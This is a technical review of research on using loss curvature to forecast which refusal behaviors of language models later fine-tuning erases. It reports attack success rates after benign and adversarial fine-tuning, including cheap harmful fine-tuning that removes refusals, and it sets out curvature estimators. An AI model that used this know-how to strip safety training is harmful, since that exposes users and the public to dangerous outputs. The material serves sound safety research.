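# Using loss curvature to predict which safety behaviors later fine-tuning erases

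## What happens to safety training when a model is fine-tuned again?

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and programming from this text, but also a good deal about making weapons and defrauding people. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and they include safety training in this stage. They show the model harmful requests paired with the answers they want, or they collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model toward the preferred kind. The model mostly learns to refuse. If asked to write malware, for example, it apologizes and declines. Some developers now aim for safe answers instead, in which the model explains why it won't help and gives only general information. This report calls a learned tendency to respond in either way a safety behavior, and the model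 at the end of safety training the safety-trained model.

Companies and hobbyists train many safety-trained models again on their own examples, so that the models write in a house style or get better at a narrow task. This later fine-tuning has two main forms. Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices for each chosen layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. Parameter-efficient methods like LoRA typically train less than 1% of the parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). Vendors of closed models also offer fine-tuning. The customer uploads data through a programming interface, and the vendor updates the model without giving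 the customer access to the weights (Stanford HAI policy brief, 2024).

Most of this fine-tuning is benign, meaning that the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to remove safety behaviors or uses data that contain harmful examples. Adversarial fine-tuning predictably weakens safety, but benign fine-tuning unexpectedly does too.

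The finding that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safety training goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Then they fine-tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. With Alpaca, the share of answers that got the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. With Dolly, it rose to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost under 20 cents, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

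Researchers now usually report such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely, so a lower rate is safer. The term "attack" is used loosely, since many of the requests are blunt questions with no trickery. Researchers decide what counts as unsafe in different ways, from searching for stock refusal phrases to using a second language model as a judge, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

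### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report some of the steepest losses in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They tested two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released, after further training on 256 safety examples (Align-256), and after further training on about ten thousand (Align-10k). The larger safety set paired highly toxic prompts from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. On HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues introduced, the Align-256 and Align-10k versions both started at an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

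The experimenters then fine-tuned every model on as few as 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. With 100 examples, five passes in batches of 20 update the weights only 25 times. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and the results are averages over two random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run.

| Starting model | ASR before | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 100 Dolly examples, full | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA |
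|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, Align-10k | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the four variants that had started at zero were between 59.6% and 85.7%. Extra safety training helped little, and the Align-256 models ended up less safe than the released models in all four full fine-tuning comparisons, although they had started out safer. The damage did not grow much with more data. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples left the Llama variants at 68% to 75%, roughly the same as after 100 examples. LoRA preserved safety far better with little data, but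 less well as the data grew.

Further fine-tuning also weakened safety on another benchmark and in a model with a different style of safety training. On StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts, Align-10k responded safely to 90.5% of requests before fine-tuning on the 100 examples and 47.0% afterwards, close to the released model's 44.8%. In a Llama model that Guo and colleagues had trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 67.0%.

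Other abilities suffered less, though the difference was smaller than one might expect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the Qwen models lost three to five points after training on 100 Alpaca examples. The Llama models lost 13 to 16 points, a large drop for 25 updates, which suggests that the training was disruptive.

The fine-tuning settings matter for reading the table. Guo and colleagues used much smaller batches than Qi and colleagues did in their main benign Llama runs, and their learning rate, which scales each update, was 2.5 times as high. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that settings like these cause most of the loss of safety. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, careful choices of learning rate, batch size and related settings cut ASR from about 16% to under 5%, and the model's answers stayed about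 as good. They also found that fine-tuning on ORCA, a benign dataset, did almost no harm, with an ASR of 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000.

However, gentle settings tend to give lower accuracy on the new task. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate reduced safety much more on most tasks, but generally gave better task accuracy. Someone who chooses a learning rate for accuracy alone may well pick the one that does more damage to safety.

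Further fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started. A smaller Qwen model became safer after training on school mathematics, with its rate of harmful answers falling from 27.0% to 8.5%. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the same model's measured rate rose to 48.7%. Much of that rise was an artifact, because the model had learned to answer everything with a single letter and the automatic judge labeled many of those letters unsafe.

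The random seed also affects how much safety is lost. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each run with five seeds. Harmfulness rose every time, but in the most extreme case the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Differences of a few points between rows of the table above therefore mean little, but a jump from zero to 60% is too large to dismiss as chance. The safest reading is that benign fine-tuning can destroy most refusals within a few dozen updates under settings that people do use, while milder settings or more favorable data leave them nearly intact.

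### Forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. The term refers to a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on new ones. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) cites work on it from as early as 1989. The usual explanation is that training on the new task overwrites weights that the old one depended on. The new data doesn't reward the model for keeping the old skill, so training doesn't correct updates that happen to damage it.

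Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes for what they saw: forgetting, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Alpaca and Dolly pair requests with answers, so a model trained on them may become more willing to answer. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the human-written answers with ones from the model they were about to fine-tune. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage, though every question still got an answer and the procedure was otherwise the same. This suggests that the damage comes more from new content or formatting, and so from forgetting, than from a habit of answering. "Forgetting" may still be too strong a word, since a handful of safety examples can bring the refusals back.

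### A narrow valley

The idea of curvature comes from a geometric picture of training, in which each of a model's weights is a coordinate. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, so the whole model is one point in a space of about eight billion dimensions, called weight space. Fine-tuning moves that point. A loss measures how badly a model does at something, and its value gives each point in the space a height. The gradient is the slope at that point. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on the new data and takes a small step downhill.

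The safety loss is a second function of the model's parameters, and benign fine-tuning does not use it. It measures how far the model's answers to harmful requests have moved from those of the safety-trained model. The safety-trained model is at the minimum of this loss because it does not differ from itself. The slope at the minimum is zero in every direction, so it can't be used to predict which parameter changes will raise the loss. The curvature, which is how quickly the loss begins to rise as the parameters move away from the minimum, varies by direction.

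When a trained model's weights move, its loss rises quickly in some directions and barely changes in others, like the ground on the sides and floor of a valley. Directions of high curvature are called sharp and those of low curvature flat. Two fine-tuning runs can move the weights equally far and do very different damage, depending on how much of the movement was in sharp directions. The Hessian and the Fisher information matrix both describe this curvature in all directions. Guo and colleagues used an estimate of the Fisher matrix to argue that refusal depends on a few sharp directions.

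There is some evidence that whether a model stays safe depends on the direction in which its weights move. *AsFT*, a workshop paper on safer fine-tuning, examined the line in weight space between a model without safety training and its safety-trained version. Moving the weights along this line preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it was strongly linked to rapid loss of safety. The paper calls this pattern a "narrow safety basin".

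Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights drifted toward those of a model deliberately made harmful. Most of the drift came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, but the score fell below 1.

That second result fits a sudden collapse in safety better than a gradual decline. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier account in which safety holds throughout a basin and collapses abruptly at its edge. If that account is right, curvature may fail to predict the collapse, because curvature at the bottom of the basin describes the loss nearby and may not reveal a sharp change further away. However, part of the abruptness may come from the measurement. A model's probability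 of refusing can fall for a long time before its actual answer changes, and safety tests measure only the answer. The loss could be rising smoothly throughout.

### The question

Forecasters try to predict which safety behaviors a model will lose in later fine-tuning, given only the safety-trained model and perhaps the new training data. Without that data, they can measure how the safety-training loss curves around the model's current weights, but they don't know how fine-tuning will move those weights. If the data is available, they can also compute the first weight updates and try the related task of ranking several planned fine-tuning runs by how much they will damage the safety behaviors.

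There is reason to think that we can predict which safety behaviors later fine-tuning will weaken. When Qi and colleagues broke their results down by category, refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than the others in both models and with every benign dataset they tried. If the new data alone determined which refusals weakened, the pattern should have changed from one dataset to the next. Something already present in the safety-trained models seems to make certain refusals fragile. Qi and colleagues suspected that the safety data or the pretraining text covered topics unevenly. Loss curvature is another possible explanation, and it is compatible with theirs, since limited training on a topic might leave a refusal that small changes in the weights can disrupt.

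A useful forecast also has to improve on what the training settings already predict. A high learning rate and small batches can be expected to do more harm than gentler settings. Curvature takes a lot of compute to estimate, so it is worth using only if it can predict which runs with the same settings will do more harm, or which behaviors a single run will erase. A forecast that works for benign fine-tuning may also fail for adversarial fine-tuning, where someone can choose data specifically to push the model out of the low-loss region.

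## How does curvature turn a weight change into a predicted loss of behavior?

To predict damage, researchers have to convert a change in billions of weights into an amount of lost behavior. The usual formula multiplies the Fisher matrix by the update on both sides and halves the result. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for safety behaviors, starting from a definition of behavior.

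### From ideal answers to a quadratic formula

They define a behavior by a distribution D of prompts paired with ideal responses. For refusing to write malware, the prompts would be requests for malware and the responses would be the refusals that the developer wants. A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x some probability. Write p₀(y | x) for that probability in the safety-trained model and p(y | x) for the same probability after fine-tuning. The loss of the behavior is the average fall in the log-probability of the ideal responses:

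loss = E[ log p₀(y | x) − log p(y | x) ], averaged over the pairs in D.

The loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A loss of 0.69 nats means that a typical ideal response has become half as likely. Each behavior has its own D and therefore its own loss, so one fine-tuning run can damage refusals about malware without affecting refusals about weapons.

Springer and colleagues then assume that the safety-trained model already matches the ideal, so that it gives every response exactly the probability that D does. Averaging over D is then the same as averaging over the safety-trained model's own answers, and the loss becomes

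loss = E[ Σ p₀(y | x) log( p₀(y | x) / p(y | x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all responses and the average over prompts. The sum is the KL divergence from the safety-trained model to the fine-tuned one. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

The last step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. Before any fine-tuning the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so it has no slope and only the curvature is left:

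loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ.

Here Δ is the update, the list of all weight changes, and F is the Hessian of the KL divergence at the safety-trained model. The approximation error shrinks with the cube of the update's length.

F is also the Fisher information matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out the identity behind this:

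F = E[ (∇ log p₀)(∇ log p₀)ᵀ ] = E[ −∇² log p₀ ],

with responses sampled from the model itself. Differentiating −log p₀ twice gives the product of gradients on the left, minus a second term, ∇²p₀ / p₀. Averaged over the model's own responses, that second term equals the second derivative of the total probability. The total is always 1, so the term vanishes. The identity is convenient because it gives second-order information from first derivatives, which training software computes anyway.

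### When the model is not at its optimum

The Hessian of the behavior loss averages −∇² log p₀ over the ideal responses in D, while the Fisher averages the same quantity over the model's responses. The two matrices are equal if the model matches D but can differ otherwise, and Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference by how badly the model fits the data.

A mismatch has a second and usually more serious effect, because the slope need not be zero any more. The expansion then reads

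loss ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ,

where g is the gradient of the behavior loss at the safety-trained model and H is its Hessian. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the update and the second with its square, so for short updates the slope matters more. It can also be negative, in which case fine-tuning makes the model safer.

The Fisher formula can't predict that fine-tuning will improve a safety behavior, because it never gives a negative number. Yet the small Qwen model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on school mathematics gave fewer harmful answers afterwards. Both released models that Guo and colleagues tested also had room to improve, as released models often do.

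In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace the exact match with a weaker condition, that near the safety-trained model the loss is at least ½ ΔᵀFΔ minus a small cubic term. This still requires the model to be at a minimum, because if the loss had any slope there, a short step downhill would make the loss negative and break the condition.

Another option is to measure loss as divergence from the safety-trained model, as in the picture of the valley, even if that model has faults. The formula then holds without assuming that the model is optimal, but it measures change in behavior, and treating all change as harm requires assuming that the starting behavior was ideal. Suppose a model refuses 90% of certain requests and fine-tuning raises this to 99%. The KL divergence is about 0.14 nats, although the model has become safer.

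There is some evidence that the slope term matters little for well-trained models. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained small image classifiers on one task and then on another, and compared the rise in the old task's loss with the slope and quadratic terms of the expansion. The quadratic term captured much of the rise, while the slope term captured little of it and sometimes had the wrong sign. However, they had trained these networks thoroughly on the old task, and safety training may leave a model further from a minimum.

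### An example with two weights

In a model with two weights and a diagonal Fisher matrix with entries 100 and 0.01, the first weight is a sharp direction and the second is a flat one. The formula multiplies half of each weight's curvature by the square of its change, then adds the results.

| Update | Length | Cost from the sharp weight | Cost from the flat weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
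| (0.1, 1) | 1.005 | 0.5 nats | 0.005 nats | 0.505 nats |
| (0.01, 2) | 2.000 | 0.005 nats | 0.02 nats | 0.025 nats |

The first update makes a typical ideal response about 40% less likely, and almost all of that drop comes from a change of 0.1 in a single weight. The second update moves the weights twice as far but does one-twentieth of the damage, so ranking the two runs by distance moved would put them in the wrong order.

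In a real model the Fisher matrix is not diagonal, so changes in different weights interact. The sharp and flat directions are the matrix's eigenvectors, each a combination of weights, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Once the update is split into components along these directions, the arithmetic is the same as in the diagonal case.

### Why a random step should be harmless

If fine-tuning on an unrelated task moved the weights in a random direction, the formula would predict almost no damage. Let the step have length η in a space of n dimensions. No direction is favored, so on average each one receives 1/n of the squared length. The average loss is therefore

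η² × trace(F) / 2n,

where the trace is the sum of all the curvatures. A random step pays for the average curvature of the whole space, however steep the worst directions are.

In a model with eight billion weights, a random step raises the loss very little. Suppose that a thousand directions have a curvature of 100 and the rest are perfectly flat. A random step of length 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.00000006 nats, while a step of the same length along one of the thousand sharp directions would raise it by 0.5 nats. If the remaining directions had a curvature of 0.01 instead of zero, the random step would still raise the loss by only 0.00005 nats. Springer and colleagues present this result as a null model, which formalizes the intuition that harmless fine-tuning should not affect safety.

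Experiments with random noise mostly support this prediction. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and tested them on 80 harmful requests. All four kept refusing over a sizable region around the starting point. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that noise of this size leaves the model's safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions.

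Fine-tuning does far more damage than noise while moving the weights less. Guo and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B models lost most of their refusals in 25 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. If they were trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, each update would have moved each weight by roughly the learning rate or less, so no weight would have moved much more than 0.00125 in total. The whole change would then have been at most about an eighth as long as the noise that had no effect.

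In their 2025 image-classifier study, Peng, Zhang and colleagues measure the discrepancy by rewriting the quadratic formula as the loss increase from a random step of the same length, multiplied by an alignment factor. The factor is 1 for a random update and grows as more of the update falls in sharp directions. In their networks it was on the order of a thousand. Gradient updates aren't random because they pass through weights that the earlier training shaped, so the null model fails even where the quadratic formula is sound.

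### Curvature without the update

A developer who knows only F can calculate the average and worst-case damage to a behavior from a step of length η. The average is η² × trace(F) / 2n, and the worst case is η² / 2 times the largest curvature. In the example with a thousand sharp directions and an otherwise flat space, the worst case is eight million times the average. Any real run lies somewhere between the two, but the developer can't tell where from F alone.

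Chen and colleagues measured something like this range directly. When they moved the weights in the most damaging direction they could find, the models lost all the tested abilities after a very short distance. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated a smaller move in the direction of a fine-tuning run on Alpaca than in a random direction, but a much larger one than in the most damaging direction.

To predict a loss, a forecaster also needs a weight update, Δ. The overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, ranks fine-tuning runs by comparing their updates with F held fixed. It omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect the ranking. A forecaster can also rank behaviors by comparing their Fisher matrices for the same update. Before training, though, at most the first few gradient steps are available, and later steps may move in other directions. Without any update, a forecaster can still guess that the behavior with the sharpest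 directions will be lost first, but this works only if fine-tuning moves the weights about equally far along each behavior's sharp directions.

### How far the approximation reaches

The formula uses the curvature at the starting weights, but the curvature changes as the weights move. Guo and colleagues estimated the safety Fisher before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The largest curvature in one block of final-layer weights rose 11.2-fold, while in many middle layers it fell. These estimates contain errors, particularly for very confident refusals. Still, a change of that size within 25 updates suggests a forecast made from the starting weights could be badly wrong by the end of fine-tuning.

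In the image classifiers, the quadratic estimate followed the rise in the old task's loss best at the very start of training on the new task. Higher-order terms also contributed. The study tracked only the first 80 updates, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is over thousands of updates.

The formula also depends only on where the weights end up. Bach and colleagues warn that a single large step can carry a model out of its safe region, while many small steps might keep it inside. Under the quadratic approximation, small steps help only if the weights end up closer to their starting point or displaced from it in flatter directions.

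A toy experiment shows how much accuracy the approximation may lose over a complete run. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-layer network to classify images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone with several methods and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The Fisher-weighted size of the weight change explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The spectral norm of the weight change, which ignores the Fisher, also explained 58%. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digits, explained 96%.

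This result is awkward for curvature, because the Fisher-weighted size is meant to approximate a KL divergence. The comparison isn't exact, since the formula approximates the divergence on the old task's inputs, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task's. Their network was also tiny, and training it to convergence probably moved the weights well outside the region where a quadratic approximation is accurate. Still, weighting by curvature did no better there than the best of the cruder measures.

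### From nats to refusals

Even an exact prediction of the loss in nats would not determine the refusal rate. Suppose a model can either refuse or comply, and always gives the more probable answer. Fine-tuning that lowers the probability of refusal from 90% to 51% raises the loss on refusal by 0.57 nats, but the model still refuses every time. A further increase of 0.04 nats lowers the probability to 49%, and the model then complies every time.

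Guo and colleagues track a quantity of this kind inside the model. Just before the first word of an answer, they take the model's highest score for any word that typically opens a refusal and subtract its highest score for any word that typically opens a compliant answer. A positive margin means the refusal word scores higher.

A threshold like this explains at least part of the sudden collapse at the edge of the basin. In the 2024 experiments with random directions, refusals held steady and then dropped almost like a step, but the experimenters had set the models to always give their most likely answer. Chen and colleagues found the same flat floor and steep sides when they scored finished answers, but a smooth curve when they scored probabilities. They doubt that the threshold explains all of it, because inside the basin the wording of the answers often changed considerably while the answers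 stayed correct.

If a model samples its answers according to their probabilities, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its refusal rate to the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.025 nats allows a change of at most 11 percentage points, and one of 0.505 nats allows about 50. A low predicted divergence therefore means the refusal rate should change little, provided that the approximation holds. A high one is harder to interpret because the KL divergence counts every change in the text, so it can be large even when the model has only learned to phrase its refusals differently.

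Thresholds also make behaviors harder to compare. A refusal that starts at a probability of 60% flips after losing 0.18 nats, while one that starts at 99% flips after losing 0.68. The second could lie in sharper directions, lose three times as many nats in the same run and still survive when the first flips. Predicting which refusals will disappear therefore requires knowing each behavior's starting margin as well as its curvature.

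## How is curvature estimated, and what do the estimates miss?

The Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Even the Fisher for a single weight matrix is too big to store. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has a down-projection matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, and the Fisher for those 59 million weights would take up nearly 7,000 terabytes.

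Someone who already has the update Δ can compute the overlap score without building the matrix. The Fisher is an average of outer products of gradients, so

ΔᵀFΔ = E[ (gᵀΔ)² ],

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of one response. A hundred responses take a hundred gradients and a hundred dot products, roughly the work of five training steps at the batch size that Guo and colleagues used. But the update has to exist first, and the safety examples have to be at hand each time. To find the sharp directions themselves, or to keep a record of the curvature once the examples are gone, researchers need a smaller stand-in for the matrix.

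### Smaller stand-ins

The common estimate that needs the least compute is the diagonal, which has one curvature value per weight. For each example, the software computes the gradient, squares every entry and adds the squares to a running average. Optimizers such as Adam already keep a similar average during training, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes reusing it. The reused values worked in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a training penalty for changing weights that mattered for an earlier task. They did much better than penalizing changes to all weights equally.

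The diagonal omits every interaction between weights. Suppose the Fisher for two weights has 50 in both diagonal positions and −50 in the other two. Under the full matrix, raising both weights by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged because the effects cancel, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 increases the loss by 1 nat. The diagonal predicts an increase of 0.5 nats in both cases. The error can be far larger in a large model. If one sharp direction is spread evenly over a thousand weights, the diagonal gives it a thousandth of its real curvature.

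When one direction dominates the curvature, storing that direction takes no more memory than storing the diagonal. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* that image generators nearly meet this condition, because their gradients on very noisy images are almost parallel. A penalty based on that single direction, combined with replay of generated examples, roughly halved forgetting on ImageNet-1k.

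Guo and colleagues instead use one block per module, which includes interactions within a weight matrix but ignores those between matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such matrices, seven in each of 32 layers. Suppose an update lowers the log-probability of refusing by the same small amount through each matrix. The full curvature score squares the total effect, while the block scores square each effect separately, so their sum is 224 times too low. If the effects cancel, the block scores overstate the damage.

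A block for a large matrix is still too big to store in full, so K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. At one word position, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the input to the matrix and the gradient at its output. K-FAC averages the outer product of each vector with itself to get the two smaller matrices. For the down-projection, they contain 222 million numbers in total, about four times the number of weights.

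K-FAC's shortcut is exact only if inputs and output gradients are statistically independent. If requests for malware produced both unusual inputs and large gradients, K-FAC would miss that correlation. A variant called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and re-estimates the curvature along each one, which takes one extra pass over the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026).

Researchers developed both methods to speed up neural network training and also use them to trace a model's behavior back to its training examples. They usually also set the curvature between layers to zero, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) does. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that even before this step, both methods replace the Hessian with a matrix that includes the curvature of the loss at the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the network itself.

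Springer and colleagues use random projection. They flatten each module's gradient into a vector and multiply it by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which reduces it to 4,096 numbers. They then build a small Fisher matrix from the shortened gradients and project each fine-tuning update the same way.

Random projection roughly preserves lengths but makes small overlaps hard to measure. The typical error in a dot product is 1/64 of the product of the two vectors' lengths, so perpendicular vectors appear to overlap slightly. For a random update to a module of 25 million weights, this error would inflate the score about 6,000-fold, and the score would mostly reflect the update's length. Real updates overlap more than random ones, but the projection still hides any alignment weaker than about 1/64. Springer and colleagues list projection noise as one possible reason their score failed to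 single out one dataset chosen to damage safety.

The last approach finds only the sharpest directions. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient with a chosen vector gives the Hessian times that vector. This takes a few times as much compute as a gradient and doesn't require forming the Hessian. Doing the same with the KL divergence from the safety-trained model gives the Fisher times the vector. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix, rescaling each time, until the sharpest direction dominates. Removing that direction and starting again gives the next one.

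*Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (Kiselev and Grabovoy, 2026) gives the compute required as the number of iterations times the number of directions times the compute for one product. Finding 64 directions in 20 iterations each would take 1,280 products, each requiring a pass over the examples. In a small test of how one extra training example changes a transformer's loss, the top directions gave almost the same answer as the whole space.

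That result may not hold for fine-tuning updates, which can have most of their length outside the sharp directions. In the earlier example with a thousand sharp directions, if each of the other directions has a curvature of 0.01, their curvatures add up to 800 times the total for the sharp ones.

The table compares the storage for one down-projection in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Estimate | Numbers stored | Main computing cost | What it leaves out |
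|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | 3.4 quadrillion | Not feasible | Interactions with other modules |
| Diagonal | 59 million | One gradient per example | All interactions between weights |
| K-FAC | 222 million | One gradient per example; a second pass for EK-FAC | Interactions with other modules; links between inputs and gradients |
| Random projection | 17 million | One gradient and one projection per example | Interactions with other modules; small overlaps |
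| Top 64 directions | 3.8 billion | Many passes over the examples | Everything outside those directions |

### Whose answers go into the gradient?

Computing a gradient requires a response as well as a prompt. The true Fisher uses responses sampled from the model, while the empirical Fisher uses the responses in a dataset. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the true one. If a model fits every example perfectly, its empirical Fisher is zero, although the Hessian generally isn't.

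The two matrices agree at a minimum if there is enough data and the model can reproduce the real distribution of answers. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement. In logistic regression problems, Kunstner and colleagues found good agreement for a classifier with 73% accuracy and poor agreement for others with at least 85%. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical version as much less useful for measuring curvature.

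Replacing each label in the dataset with one sampled from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, using the same number of gradients as the empirical Fisher. A language model has to generate its responses first, but this takes little extra time for a hundred short refusals. Even so, Springer et al. and Guo et al. both derive their formulas for the true Fisher and then measure the empirical one.

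Continual-learning researchers often estimate curvature with the diagonal of the Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of computing this diagonal. The exact method takes a gradient for every possible class of every example and weights it by the model's probability for that class. A faster version does this for only 500 examples. Two other methods use one class per example, either sampled from the model's predictions or the correct one, which gives the empirical Fisher.

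The fifth method adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so opposing gradients cancel, even though each would have added to the curvature estimate on its own. Van de Ven suspects that programmers adopted this method for speed, because PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it, so it is probably the most widely used version.

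Van de Ven tested all five methods on a set of small images split into five two-class tasks, and ran each method 30 times.

| Fisher computation | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled class | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Correct class only (empirical) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

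Van de Ven calls the exact method substantially better, but the standard errors are around 0.7 points, so its lead over the empirical Fisher is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. All five methods did far better than using none.

On an easier test with handwritten digits, all five methods reached about 99% accuracy, but the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. EWC users can correct for this by tuning the penalty, but someone forecasting a loss in nats has no penalty to tune. Curvature values from papers that use different estimators also can't be compared directly.

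Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples when resources are limited. Exact computation is impossible for whole responses from a language model, because there are too many possible responses to sum over, but it is feasible for a single word, such as the first word of an answer.

### Examples the model already fits

In a classifier, the gradient of the loss at the outputs is the model's probabilities minus the correct answer. It shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident and correct, and the empirical Fisher shrinks with its square. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) attributes EWC's poor record to this shrinkage. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the logits (the model's raw output scores) while computing the Fisher, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. In the image test with the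 largest gain, accuracy after the last task rose from 11.4% to 66.2%.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the same weakness extends well beyond classifiers. With the empirical Fisher, EWC's full penalty is, to first order, the squared change in each old example's loss, averaged over the examples. Each example is therefore weighted in proportion to the squared size of its loss gradient at the output. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − ε, the weight is on the order of ε², so cutting the error tenfold cuts the weight a hundredfold. When ε is small, the penalty gives the example almost no protection, although later training can still make the model forget it.

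To correct this, Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of that output gradient. The penalty then depends on how far the output moves in the direction that changes the loss, regardless of the loss's current slope. The division is undefined when the gradient is zero, so Wiest adds a constant to the divisor, equal to 1% of the median squared size. Examples that the model fits extremely well still count for very little.

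Wiest flipped 5% of the training labels for a small two-class network. The network fitted the flipped examples badly, and they accounted for 78% of the total curvature in the empirical Fisher before the correction and 5% after it. The sharpest direction of the uncorrected matrix mostly reflected the wrong labels. After the correction, the sharpest direction was almost identical to the one computed from the clean examples.

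The practical gains were smaller. On ImageNet-R, a set of images in unusual styles, Wiest trained a vision model on ten tasks in ten different orders. The correction raised final accuracy from 64.2% to 66.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.9 to 3.1 points). On three language tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, it made no detectable difference. Ordinary EWC scored 57.0% there with or without the penalty, so that test had little power to show an improvement. Drawing labels from the model instead of the dataset gave no clear gain in either setting.

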